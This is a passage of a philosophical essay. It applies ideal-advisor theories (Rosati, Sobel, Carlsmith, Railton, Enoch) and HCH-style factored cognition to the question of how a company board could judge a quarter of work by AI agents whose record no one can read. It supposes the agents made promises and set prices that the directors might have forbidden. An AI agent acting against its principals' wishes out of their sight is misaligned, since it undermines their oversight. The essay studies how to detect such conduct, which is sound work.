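The essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers whether these objections also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. It addresses the problem of many judgments by simulating several versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. One reader asked why a vote would be acceptable within a person when nobody accepts one as the final answer to conflicts between people.

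Another commenter on the essay rejected the idea that a judge has to live a life to assess it. A heroin addict knows what heroin is like and thinks he should take it, but his opinion is not a good reason to give it to him. The commenter proposed a judge who accurately predicts how the addict would feel without feeling it herself, and then assesses the prediction by the values the person has now. She would have no memories to erase. This seems to be the best reply to Sobel, but it works only if a prediction can capture what matters about an experience.

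Loeb raises more practical objections. Learning enough to be fully informed would take lifetimes, and a person's judgment might keep changing as new information came in. A theorist could limit the information to present-day science, but then what is good for someone would depend on when she lived. The usual reply is that an imaginary person can have as many lifetimes as she needs. That gives her enough time, but her judgment might still never settle.

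Rosati's conflict between sensibilities mostly disappears when the information is a firm's record, because the directors are not choosing what sort of people to become. A director can sympathize with both a rural pharmacist and a warehouse manager who has to pay for long deliveries, just as a judge can listen to two sides. More memory would help her with the cost models, but it would not resolve the conflict that Rosati's adviser faces.

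Sobel's worry about serial experience applies here almost unchanged, because a director has to read documents in some order. A director who reads the cost models first may treat the pharmacists' complaints as the regrettable result of long distances, while one who starts with the complaints may see the cost models as excuses. The board can check for this without making anyone forget what they have read, by having its seven directors read the documents in different orders. If they then disagree, order may be the cause, but they couldn't tell from the disagreement which order was right.

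Loeb's point about time applies to a record as long as July's. His worry about where to stop is less serious for a firm, because last quarter's record stopped growing when the quarter ended. The firm can still learn facts outside that record later, such as whether a forecast shortage happened.

### Settling for less than everything

Most of these objections depend on what "full" means. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which a person knows all there is to know about her options. If "full information" meant all that the person is *capable* of knowing, he thinks Rosati might accept the revised account. Murphy likewise suggests that a theory that required less information might avoid both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

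Norlin's amendment is harder to apply to a record. A director can read any one page of it but not all of them, so no single body of information counts as "all she is capable of knowing". She could reach her limit by spending a year on pricing or by spending it on suppliers.

Fumagalli's defense of informed preferences is a recent, detailed version of the modest approach. He argues that even partly inconsistent preferences can be a sound guide to a person's welfare. Critics reply that economists can't reconstruct such preferences, because people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Fumagalli answers that economists can often build on the choices that stay consistent, and that experiments show people are often willing to revise inconsistent choices once they notice them.

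He illustrates this with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. One option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. If her choice changes with some feature of the setting that shouldn't matter, the economist treats the ranking as undetermined, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about what the options are. Bernheim admits that the method may rank few options where inconsistency is widespread, but Fumagalli thinks it rarely is.

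The syringe deal would probably pass this test, since a board that objects to the promise is likely to object however it hears about it. The rural prices are less likely to pass. Fumagalli's informed chooser has accurate information about her options, such as goods at various prices, and can grasp all of it. When the information covers a quarter's work by several thousand agents, someone first has to decide which of it to give her. His defense makes it reasonable to give the directors less than full information, but it doesn't specify how much they should get.

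Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask which reasons a person has. Gerald Gaus says that a person has the reasons she would find through a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. In his example, someone has no reason to cross a bridge that looks unsafe, but would have one if she were an engineer who had just completed a study showing that it was much safer than it looked. Tyndal points out in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities* that the difference here comes from new information, not better reasoning. Gaus doesn't explain which information a person should be expected to have. We might expect someone to look at the weather report beside her but not to master electromagnetic theory.

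Tyndal proposes asking which information a person has a responsibility to acquire. This suits directors, who have duties of that kind, but it could lead us to ask the wrong question about the board. Directors who did all the checking anyone could reasonably expect would be blameless for missing the rural prices, and we still would not know whether they would have endorsed those prices.

### Which facts are relevant

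Baker explains in a footnote why a theory of all practical reasons cannot simply say that the director must know every relevant fact. If reasons depend on what the informed person would choose, the theorist cannot use reasons to decide which facts that person needs. Bernard Williams offers a way around this by counting a fact as relevant if learning it would change what the person is disposed to do. Baker replies that whether a fact changes someone's disposition can depend on what she already believes.

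The circle would disappear if something other than the person's own choices determined which facts were relevant. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable or good. On that view, a fact about the rural prices is relevant if it bears on whether they were good. But the directors would then have to find out what was good, and their endorsement would no longer set the standard.

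Some notation makes the problem easier to see for a reader with limited capacity. The notation and the examples below are original analysis, not taken from these philosophers. Let *x* be the record, *P* a director, and *V*(*y*) the verdict that *P* reaches after taking in *y*, which is either "endorse" or "object". A summary *S* is *adequate* for *P* if

*V*(*S*) = *V*(*x*).

A summary that omits the syringe deal is inadequate if *P* would object to the deal, even if every sentence in the summary is true. A false summary can also be adequate by luck. If *P* would have endorsed the quarter after reading the whole record, "Everything went well" is adequate as long as she believes it, even if it is false.

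The larger difficulty is that *P* cannot take in *x*. *V*(*x*) then doesn't exist, so we can't test whether *S* is adequate by checking that *V*(*S*) equals *V*(*x*). We could instead compare *V*(*S*) with the verdict of *P\**, an imagined, enhanced director who can understand the whole record. But this helps only if *P\** still represents *P*'s judgment, which is the claim in dispute in premise 2 of the dilemma.

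One repair is to drop *V*(*x*) altogether. Call *S* *stable* for *P* if, for every extract *e* from the record that she could read along with it,

*V*(*S* + *e*) = *V*(*S*).

She has read enough when nothing more that she could manage to read would change her mind. Tyndal mentions in a note that Gaus had a similar idea about beliefs, which was that a justified set of beliefs would ideally remain stable under sustained criticism and new information. The test is also practical, because a single extract that changes her verdict proves that a summary is unstable. A search that finds no such extract is weaker evidence that the summary is stable, since someone may have searched badly.

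Under this definition, a summary that uses up all of *P*'s reading time counts as stable however bad it is, because she cannot read any extract along with it. So the test makes sense only for summaries that leave her plenty of spare capacity.

### A thousand acceptable contracts

Stability can give the wrong result even with a short summary. Suppose the agents signed 1,000 small contracts during the quarter, each committing 0.08 percent of the firm's purchasing to the same manufacturer for five years. The directors would accept any one of these contracts, but together they commit 80 percent of the firm's purchasing, and the directors would object to anything above 50 percent.

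The summary *S* reads: "The agents signed a number of small supply contracts on normal terms." After reading it, *P* has time to read 100 of the contracts. Those add up to 8 percent of purchasing, so she still endorses what the agents did that quarter. She would have to read 626 for the total to pass 50 percent. No extract short enough for her to read would change her verdict, so *S* is stable, but she would object if she could take in the whole record.

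Whether seeing the same name 100 times should make her suspicious depends on how someone chose the contracts. If she knows they were drawn at random, she has strong evidence about the rest, but if someone picked them because they named this manufacturer, she learns only that at least 100 such contracts exist. A random sample is therefore much more useful to a board than the same number of selected pages, though it will usually miss a single improper promise like the syringe deal.

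A better repair is to let *e* be any true statement about the record that *P* could read along with *S*, including statements that nobody wrote down. "Eighty percent of our purchasing now goes to one manufacturer" takes a few seconds to read and immediately changes her verdict, so the summary now counts as unstable, as it should. The same change helps with the rural prices, since no agent recorded that rural hospitals were paying more. But the test now covers far more statements than there are pages in the record, and nobody can try them all.

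Checking facts one at a time wouldn't be enough anyway, because some matter only in combination. Suppose the agents let the contract with a backup syringe supplier expire, and the main supplier plans to close its factory for repairs in March. Neither fact alone would trouble the directors, but together they mean that hospitals will run out of syringes. A record of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and the contracts example depends on hundreds of facts at once. Someone who knows what to look for can skip nearly all of these combinations by adding up purchases or comparing supply dates. Someone who doesn't would have to search through the pairs, which a person could never finish and which would take a lot of computation even for AI.

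### Two true summaries and opposite verdicts

Two true summaries, *S*₁ and *S*₂, can both be stable and still lead *P* to opposite verdicts only if she cannot read them together or if the order in which she reads them affects her verdict. Suppose she can read them together and order makes no difference. Because both summaries are stable, her final verdict is *V*(*S*₁) if she reads *S*₁ first and *V*(*S*₂) if she reads *S*₂ first. Since she reaches the same verdict in either order, *V*(*S*₁) = *V*(*S*₂).

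A director might have time to read only one of two long reports on the rural prices. One traces each price to the cost of serving that hospital, while the other follows each rural hospital through the quarter and shows how few alternatives it had. She might endorse the prices after reading the first report but object after reading the second, with no time left to read anything that would change her mind. Extra capacity would help here because she could read both.

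Even someone who could read the entire record might have no single *V*(*x*) if their judgment depends on the order in which they read it. Two sentences could be enough for order to matter: "The agents charged each hospital roughly what it cost to serve" and "The agents charged most where hospitals had nowhere else to buy." A director who reads about the cost first may see the lack of alternatives as another effect of distance. One who reads about the lack of alternatives first may think that the agents looked for costs to justify what they could get away with charging. Ten documents alone can be read in 3,628,800 different orders.

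Some of these differences are ordinary mistakes. Baker describes checks that an ideal agent might make on her own motives, such as asking whether she has imagined one situation more vividly than the alternative. A director who made that check and read everything again might find that the reading order no longer mattered. If it still mattered, the verdict would be undetermined under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because neither reading contains a demonstrable error.

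An undetermined verdict can still be useful. Fumagalli notes that when people's willingness to pay for something varies with how it is presented, economists can sometimes set plausible upper and lower bounds on it. Similarly, all seven directors might accept a rural price gap of up to 3 percent and reject one above 15 percent, whatever their reading order. The agents would then have clear direction except on gaps between 3 and 15 percent. We would need evidence to know whether the undetermined range is usually narrow. Fumagalli's evidence that inconsistency is limited comes from choices simple enough for people to understand, so it offers little guidance about records that no one can read.

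### What a board can still ask for

Knowing every fact is not a workable standard for the actual directors. Limiting it to "every fact in the record" avoids Baker's objection, but meeting even that standard would take far more time and memory than any of them has.

Knowing every relevant fact is still a workable standard where the board has decided in advance what matters. Its standing rules might forbid the agents from promising to avoid a competitor, or from committing more than half of the firm's purchasing to one manufacturer. The rules then determine which facts are relevant. This avoids the circle that worried Baker and lets AI readers check the whole record against each rule. Those checks would catch both the syringe deal and the thousand contracts, but they would miss the rural prices unless someone had thought to write a rule about comparing regions.

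Directors can also get a vivid sense of some of what happened by spending a week in a rural pharmacy or talking to the owner of the smaller syringe company. They could not do this for everyone the firm affected, and they might give too much weight to the people they met. Visits are more useful for suggesting questions than for judging the quarter. A director who has watched a pharmacist put off an order is more likely to ask about rural prices.

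A short, accurate and stable summary is enough for the board to judge a particular piece of conduct. It is a much less convincing basis for endorsing a whole quarter's conduct, because nobody can tell whether some total or combination of facts would change the board's mind.

True answers come closest to what the directors need. They don't change the directors themselves, and they can include totals and comparisons that nobody wrote down. The directors could even test whether their verdict is stable by asking if any true statement about the quarter, short enough for them to read, would change it. The answer might often be yes, since a true but one-sided statement can change a reader's mind until she hears the context. The directors would then ask for both the statement and its context, and repeat the question until the answer was no. Even then, asking questions in a different order might have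 led to a different verdict.

This assumes that the answers are true, but in a real firm the directors would have to get them from AI systems whose work they could not fully check. Even true answers help a director understand some matters more than others. A director who learns that 80 percent of purchasing goes to one manufacturer knows what is wrong and can explain it to a colleague. But if she asks whether costs justified the rural price gap and gets a truthful "yes", she may still not understand how the cost models support that answer, in which case she would not meet the comprehension requirement.

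## Whether an enhanced principal still speaks for the actual one

A director who hears a true answer but cannot follow the reasons for it needs some change to herself, such as a better memory or new concepts, because information alone is not enough. According to premise 2 of the dilemma, a change big enough to help would produce someone whose verdict may not be hers. The premise is clearly false for some changes and plausible for others, so it matters which change we imagine.

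### Six ways to improve a director

The table lists six changes in rough order of strength, along with the gaps each would close (volume, joint complexity, speed and missing concepts). The list, like the hospital examples, is original analysis.

| Change | Gap it closes | What else it may change in her |
|---|---|---|
| More facts | None of the four, but it corrects a summary that left something out | Desires that rested on a mistake |
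| Centuries of reading time | Part of volume, since she forgets much of what she reads | Her attachments, her patience and her sense of what is urgent |
| Perfect memory | The rest of volume | Forgiveness, and anything else that depends on forgetting |
| Larger working memory | Joint complexity | Rules and loyalties she keeps because she can't work out every case |
| New concepts | Missing concepts | The categories she judges by, such as "fair price" |
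| A mind of a different order | All four, including speed | Possibly everything |

Giving the principal more facts is the least worrying kind of enhancement. If a director objects to the syringe deal once she hears about it, nobody would say that the objection belongs to someone else. In an essay on idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the similar example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he knew that it was a simple robot with no consciousness. But some facts are about the person who learns them. Carlsmith's Betty is passionate about a cause and would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a wish to impress a friend. She would be learning where one of her values came from, rather than correcting a mistake about the world as Alfred would, and someone else in her position might keep the cause anyway.

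Extra time could also change a director, since after 300 years with the record she will have spent most of her life on one quarter of one firm's business. With a perfect memory, she would recall a supplier's late deliveries from decades ago as clearly as yesterday's and might never trust that supplier again.

A larger working memory could change her more subtly. Suppose the board has a rule against promising to avoid a competitor, because nobody can foresee what each promise will lead to. A director who could trace all the consequences might decide that the rule only made up for limited foresight, and start approving such promises case by case. She would be better informed but would no longer share the other directors' attitude to rules. Sobel raised the general worry in 1994. In a passage Murphy quotes, he objects that the limits these theories idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping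 our capacity to value" as we do. For example, people make promises partly because the future is uncertain, and they trust colleagues partly because they can't check everything.

The ranking is only rough. New concepts come later in the table than a larger working memory because they seem more likely to change what a person cares about, even though directors learn new concepts whenever they take a course and nobody has ever had a working memory a hundred times the normal size.

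A director needs only more facts to judge the syringe deal. To judge the rural prices, a director would probably need a larger working memory and perhaps new concepts. A considered verdict on the whole quarter might require a fundamentally different kind of mind.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks people talk too casually about full information, as if an ordinary person could have it after a few modest improvements. He guesses that a being with full information, if the phrase means anything, would be more like a god. He imagines a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him "galaxy Joe".

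Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world, which is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines that somehow seem to be flowing. Joe has no concept of what the machines are computing or of the format they use. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the appeal to Joe as he is now, but he warily suggests that it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is "no".

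Joe can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies and leans toward them. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced him, because he would then *be* galaxy Joe, but that doesn't help him decide whether to trust the procedure. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, by Joe's own standards, that Joe can't see, or he may be an alien who happens to have started out as Joe. Carlsmith asks whether there is any answer to which of these he is.

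The puzzle doesn't depend on whether galaxy Joe is the same person as Joe. Carlsmith allows that some looser psychological continuity might be enough for galaxy Joe's attitudes to count.

An enhanced director could put the board in a similar position. Suppose the agents closed half the firm's rural depots, and a director with a galaxy-sized brain endorsed this for reasons none of the seven could grasp. The board would know only that someone who used to be one of them approved. The directors would still be better off than Joe, because he has to choose between ultimate ends, while most of what a hospital supplier does serves ends its board already understands. The directors could check whether rural hospitals still received their supplies, and if they didn't, the enhanced director would have to justify the closures.

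### Nothing to hold fixed

Carlsmith argues that the natural remedy, raising the director's intelligence while keeping her values the same, is much harder to specify for a person than for some machines. He imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into one identifiable slot in its design. They could increase Clippy's knowledge and intelligence, then check the slot to confirm that its goal had not changed. But they would not need to idealize Clippy to learn its values, because they could read them in the slot.

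Carlsmith assumes that people's beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate part that holds their values. On the theory he is examining, idealizing subjectivism, an idealization procedure turns this tangle into coherent values, which are the person's *because* the procedure produces them. So a designer can't obey the instruction "don't change her values" by comparing the output with her true values, since the output defines them.

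This threatens the tracking requirement, which assumes there is some fact about what the actual director cares about, though Carlsmith himself notes that the missing slot may be disputed. When a director's values are a tangle, the requirement can still exclude large changes to them, even if it can't settle small ones. If anyone cares about anything, a director who has argued for small hospitals for twenty years cares about them, so a procedure that left her indifferent to them would have changed her values. Unlike a person, a board also has a charter, minutes and standing rules. These work a little like Clippy's slot, though they cover only part of what the directors want and someone has to interpret them.

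It can also be hard to tell learning from manipulation. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would change him too. If his idealized self read it, that self would call the change an insight, but the altruist today might call it brainwashing. One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could convince people of anything. Carlsmith thinks this counts against a source of influence but doesn't prove manipulation. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and nobody calls that brainwashing. The test can also miss a harmful idea that persuades people only because of its particular content.

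The board could imagine a version of this test in which one copy of a director hears an expert briefing in favor of the rural prices and another copy hears an equally expert briefing against them. If each copy agrees with the briefing she heard, the director's verdict reflects the briefing more than it reflects her.

### Who chooses the procedure

Many procedures could make a director smarter, so someone has to choose one. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing and finds problems with each.

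We might pick an idealization procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But we could apply the same procedure to a dog. Carlsmith asks whether an owner deciding whether to have Fido put down should consult a galaxy-brained former Fido. If not, we need to explain why humans are different. He adds, following David Hume, that if facts can't determine what people should want for its own sake, then complete facts can't either, and galaxy Joe would still have to settle conflicts among his own values. A designer could specify that he settle them with empathy, or while calm, but the facts give us no reason to prefer empathy or calm. A director who reads about the syringe deal calmly may miss something that an angry one would notice.

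Another option is to let the person's actual attitudes decide how she is idealized. The board could vote on how it wants to be idealized, but the directors may disagree about that as well, and a vote can't settle a dispute over which voting rule to use. Carlsmith also asks why someone's views about procedure should overrule everything else she cares about. If her favorite procedure led her to give up something she cherishes, she could take that as a reason to drop the procedure. Some people would also choose badly, and might pick a procedure that ended inquiry early and left them permanently ignorant.

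That suggests letting the person's *idealized* attitudes decide, which is circular until someone specifies the idealization. Requiring the procedure to endorse itself is too weak a test, because someone who brainwashed a person into maximizing paperclips could also make the victim grateful for it. Carlsmith also considers mixed schemes, such as having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years and take no step that ten further copies would reject after another thousand. He sees no reason to prefer these numbers to a hundred copies or a billion years, and he compares choosing them to a contest to name the largest number.

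He still sees some use in idealized selves. Different idealization procedures might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, he thinks none of his plausible idealized selves would devote its resources to eating bricks. But he denies that any of them has authority over him unless he gives it. The adviser he trusts most is an imaginary "ghost" of himself that has unlimited patience, can go anywhere in space and time, and can replay history with changes, but can't comprehend anything he can't. In the table's terms, he gives the ghost facts and time but not a better brain. When he imagines ghosts that build civilizations and galaxy brains of their own, he starts to lose confidence in them.

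A board could likewise defer to an enhanced director, much as it might appoint an arbitrator. Her verdict would bind the firm because the actual directors had chosen her, and they could dismiss her. But appointing her doesn't show that they would have endorsed her verdict. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that the surer people already are of their values, the more they stand to lose by deferring to a process they poorly understand.

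### Rosati's objection from authority

Rosati is best known for doubting that a fully informed person is possible at all, but she also argues that such a person might lack authority over the original. As Norlin reports it, the argument has these steps:

1. What is good for a person must connect with what she cares about.
2. To understand all her options, her fully informed self may need emotional capacities that she lacks.
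3. Someone with those capacities may care about different things.
4. The actual person may then not care what her informed self wants for her.

Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathize with her friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and wants her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, that wish may not move her. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would order chocolate pie gives her no reason to order it.

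According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks becoming fully informed changes someone's personality in so many ways that they could acquire repugnant traits. But she is unsure how far to press this objection, because she doesn't think the informed self has to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She thinks it can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view.

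That qualification matters for the board because the directors want a better-informed view out of worry that the agents may have done something the directors would have forbidden. An enhanced director can address that worry only if she still shares it, though her tastes may otherwise have changed a great deal. Norlin observes that whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted is an empirical question, and a board could partly answer it for itself by asking its directors whose advice they would accept.

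### An adviser who considers the actual person

Railton's adviser, A+, was meant to account for differences between a person's actual and informed selves. Shemmer shows why this matters with an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the laborer. So Railton asks what the informed self would want the laborer to want in the laborer's situation.

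The adviser also helps with what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, in which an idealization changes the fact it was meant to reveal. Suppose we want to know whether the agents are hiding information from a director, and we ask what she would say if she were fully informed. She would say they aren't, because we have just told her everything. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the adviser as a way to avoid this. If we instead ask the informed director about the *actual* director's position, she can answer that the agents are hiding a great deal.

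This fixes the mistake about the director's situation but doesn't protect against a change in what the adviser cares about. Shemmer points out that asking what one person wants another to want may reveal only the first person's goals. John may want his neighbor to sweep their shared path because John likes it clean. Similarly, an adviser who wants leisure for herself and hard work for the actual person she advises may simply enjoy seeing that person suffer. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

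Circularity is less of a problem for the board because it isn't trying to define anyone's good. It can ask the adviser to apply the concerns the directors have now. Zhuang thinks Railton cannot do the same. He argues that Railton has three unattractive options for explaining what idealized David would want David to want. If nobody can tell, the account ends up circular. If the answer depends on David's present desires, his good is no longer independent of his state of mind, and Railton's realism requires that independence. If it depends on desires that only the idealized David has, it lacks force for David as he is. A board can accept the dependence on present desires because it wants to know whether the firm followed *its* wishes.

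Sobel defends a looser connection to the actual person. Travelers who ask locals which restaurants are good don't feel alienated from a recommendation even if it reflects tastes they haven't formed yet. They trust locals they expect to be like themselves in the ways that matter. By that standard, the ghost could give a director useful advice, but galaxy Joe probably couldn't, because she would have no idea whether his tastes resembled hers.

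### What an adviser could get across

Shemmer argues that trying to state Railton's theory precisely reveals a further limit on the adviser. He imagines someone about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, thinking it is gin. The drinker's informed self, his adviser, wants him not to want it. If a desire not to drink simply appeared in his head, it would be unconnected to his beliefs and plans, and it would be odd for an adviser to wish that on him. If we instead imagine that he has all the adviser's information, he is no longer distinct from the adviser.

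A man might learn only that his informed self wants him to put the glass down. Shemmer thinks this works if it would be rational for him to go along, which depends on whether his informed self could justify the advice. It needn't justify the advice to him personally, as long as someone he could reasonably trust could understand the justification. So what an informed self can reasonably want for someone depends on what it could convey.

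An adviser can easily justify warning a man about a glass of petrol, because he can test the liquid and already wants to live. If he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, a recommendation of vanilla is harder to justify to him, because the adviser's preference came from an experience that doesn't connect with any goal he has. Shemmer also rules out advice that rests on private experiences nobody could verify, and advice that would change whenever the adviser's tastes did. If someone's informed self went through a religious conversion that the facts permitted but didn't require, that self couldn't reasonably want the original person to follow.

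Shemmer accepts that the constraint, as an account of what is good for people, clashes with our intuitions. In one of his examples, a bigot's informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man and comes back free of his prejudice. Most readers will think the bigot's life would go better if he changed too. But the bigot would conclude that his informed self had gone mad, and nothing the informed self could tell him would convince him otherwise.

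The constraint suits a board better, because the directors are asking whether someone else's verdict may count as theirs. If the enhanced director approves the rural prices because of a cost model that an economist they trust could check, her verdict connects with their existing wish to cover the firm's costs. If she approves because she has come to see distance as beautiful, they can disregard her verdict. If no human expert could follow a verdict, whether it may count as theirs would depend on whether they could reasonably trust some AI system to follow it for them.

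### Changing her one step at a time

In his 1997 thesis, Beaulieu answers Rosati more directly. She had argued that full-information theories identify people with their present motives, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. He replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. He accepts that full information would change a person's motives, but argues that the changes would be beneficial. It is hard to say by whose standards. The enhanced director will probably think she has improved, but so would Carlsmith's grateful victim of brainwashing. For the actual director to judge, she would first need to understand the changes.

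We could make that easier by changing the principal gradually and letting each version approve the next before it exists. Each version approves a change she hasn't yet undergone, which avoids the easy self-endorsement that worried Carlsmith. She also only has to assess someone slightly cleverer than herself.

But small risks add up. Suppose it takes 200 steps to reach a director who understands the whole quarter, and each step independently has a 0.99 chance of preserving her values. The chance that all of them do is

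0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The chance falls below one half after 69 steps. For the whole series to be 95 percent safe, each step would need to be about 99.97 percent safe, or roughly one failure in 3,900 steps.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If each step is 99 percent safe taken alone, but failures tend to occur together, the overall chance could be as high as 0.99. If failures almost never coincide, it could be as low as zero. Suppose half of all methods of enhancement are perfectly safe and the other half preserve her values 98 percent of the time at each step. The average is still 99 percent, but the chance of getting through all 200 steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.51. Surviving the early steps would then be evidence that she was using a safe method. On the other hand, later steps might be more dangerous because they involve stranger minds. (If 0.99 means the chance that a step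 is safe *given that all the earlier ones were*, the answer is 0.13 with no need for independence.)

Values can also change by degrees. If each of 200 steps moved her values one unit in a random direction, they would typically end up about √200, or 14, units from where they began. If every step moved them in the same direction, they would end up 200 units away. In both cases, each version of her might approve the next, because a one-unit change seems small.

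This is a little like growing up. People mostly accept each year's small changes, but few would take a forty-year-old's opinions as evidence of what she wanted when she was ten. Likewise, the director who gives approval at step 150 is someone the board has never met. It would be safer to have the original director approve each step, but this works only for as long as she can follow what is happening.

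### Detecting a fact and setting a standard

So far, the enhanced director's attitudes have mattered because her endorsement was supposed to be the standard. They matter much less if she is looking for a fact. Enoch's "Why Idealize?" illustrates this difference with a watch, since the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows.

Enoch's argument is aimed at philosophers who define what is good for someone by her idealized desires. As Sobel sets it out, these philosophers have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those give hopeless answers. Idealized desires give better answers, but the only good reasons for using them assume that the desires track some truth. Sobel replies that a well-informed desire is more truly a desire *for its object*, because someone who wants a thing only under a false description doesn't, in a sense, want that thing. The title of Enoch's rejoinder,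 *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, suggests that he was not persuaded.

The board can use Enoch's distinction without settling that dispute. Suppose it had told the agents never to promise a manufacturer that they would avoid its rivals. Whether the syringe deal broke this instruction depends on what the agents wrote and what the instruction forbade. A reader with a galaxy-sized brain could work that out, and her taste for ricocheting light would not affect the answer.

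In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton borrows from Hume a "sensible knave" who recognizes injustice but doesn't care about it. The knave lies and steals whenever it suits him. He can tell just institutions from ones that only look just, and his schemes rely on the difference. He admits that his own attitude is unjust and asks why that should matter to him. Someone like this could be an excellent judge of whether the agents broke a rule. The board would need reason to think he was reporting honestly, but it wouldn't need him to share its values.

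Tracking is much easier to ensure for questions of this kind. The board fixes the question before enhancing anyone, so the enhancement can't change what would count as a right answer. The board can also plant a few known violations in the record to see whether the enhanced reader finds them. It can use several readers with different values, and if they disagree about whether a promise appears in the record, at least one of them is wrong. None of these checks is available when her attitude sets the standard. Two enhanced directors may disagree about whether the rural prices were acceptable overall even if both understood everything perfectly.

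In the dilemma, *t*, the greatest idealization at which the verdict is still the board's, can be very high for questions of fact. Suppose the board has a rule that no hospital pays more than 10 percent above what it costs to serve. Checking the rural prices against this rule could take a huge working memory and concepts that nobody on the board has, but giving the directors both would do little harm, because they have already decided what matters. Premise 2 is much more convincing when the board has no rule and wants to know how it *would* feel about the prices.

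Real questions often fall in between. Accountants can divide the cost of a truck among the five hospitals it supplies in several reasonable ways, so even "what it costs to serve" leaves something for the board to decide. An instruction to "treat hospitals fairly" leaves much more to decide. An enhanced reader could search the minutes for what the directors meant by "fairly" and might find that they never considered rural hospitals. Anything she then added would be her own view of fairness.

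### When seven directors become seven enhanced directors

Enhancement could also make a board's members disagree with one another. Suppose all seven would currently approve the rural prices, and enhancement gives each an independent 10 percent chance of changing sides. The chance that all seven still agree is 0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷, or about 48 percent. A majority would still approve in more than 99 percent of cases, so the disagreement matters much more if the board needs unanimity than if it decides by majority.

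If directors read the same record, any changes of mind would probably be correlated, so they might all reverse their verdict and still agree. Unanimity among enhanced directors is therefore weak evidence that they still speak for the actual ones.

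## Replacing one enhanced mind with many ordinary people

Galaxy Joe is a single enhanced mind, and so is each of the seven directors. Paul Christiano has proposed a different idealized principal, a very large group of unenhanced people. If such a group could collectively understand the hospital supplier's quarter, premise 2 of the dilemma would hardly apply, because no one's memory, concepts or brain would have changed.

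### People who consult copies of themselves

In 2016, Christiano described the group by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. This arrangement is called *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it his best way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

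One problem is that the definition can go round in a circle. If Hugh responds to a question by putting the same question to the machine, nothing settles the answer, and Christiano accepts that HCH is then not uniquely defined. Limiting the depth removes the circle. For a director and a question *Q*:

- HCH₀(*Q*) is the answer she gives alone.
- HCHₙ(*Q*) is the answer she gives when she can put questions of her own to HCHₙ₋₁.

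*Factored Cognition*, by the research organization Ought, asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and being able to hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of oneself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy can then have 100 assistants of its own. After three rounds, the group has 1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101 members. Together they think for about 250,000 hours, or 126 working years, but nobody works for more than 15 minutes. This is an advantage over the director who spends 300 years with the record, because nobody has time to become a different person.

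*Factored cognition* is Ought's term for breaking difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by people "who don't know the big picture". HCH works as an idealized principal only if the judgments we want from it can be split up this way. Counting contracts can be, but deciding whether a pricing policy was fair may not be.

Nobody can assemble a million copies of a director, but AI developers might train systems to imitate her answers and arrange those systems in a tree. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders uses HCH to bound what such a system could accomplish with a human overseer. The board has a simpler question, which is whether the imagined group would have endorsed what the organization did last quarter.

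### A tree that reads 1.3 billion tokens

The transcripts from July 2026 came to at least 1.3 billion tokens, under the low assumption used earlier. Suppose the hospital supplier's record is that long and each reader reads 2,000 tokens of it, about 1,500 words. Each reader writes a 200-token report, and each supervisor reads ten reports and writes another of the same length.

| Level | People | Tokens of the record behind each report |
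|---|---|---|
| Readers | 650,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 65,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 6,500 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 650 | 2 million |
| 4 | 65 | 20 million |
| 5 | 7 | up to 200 million |
| 6 | 1 | 1.3 billion |

The tree has six levels above the readers and 722,223 people in all. Nobody, including the person at the top, reads more than 2,000 tokens. Reading that many takes just over six minutes at 238 words a minute, so the seven rounds of reading take about 44 minutes, plus the time for writing reports. One person would need 34 years to read the same record.

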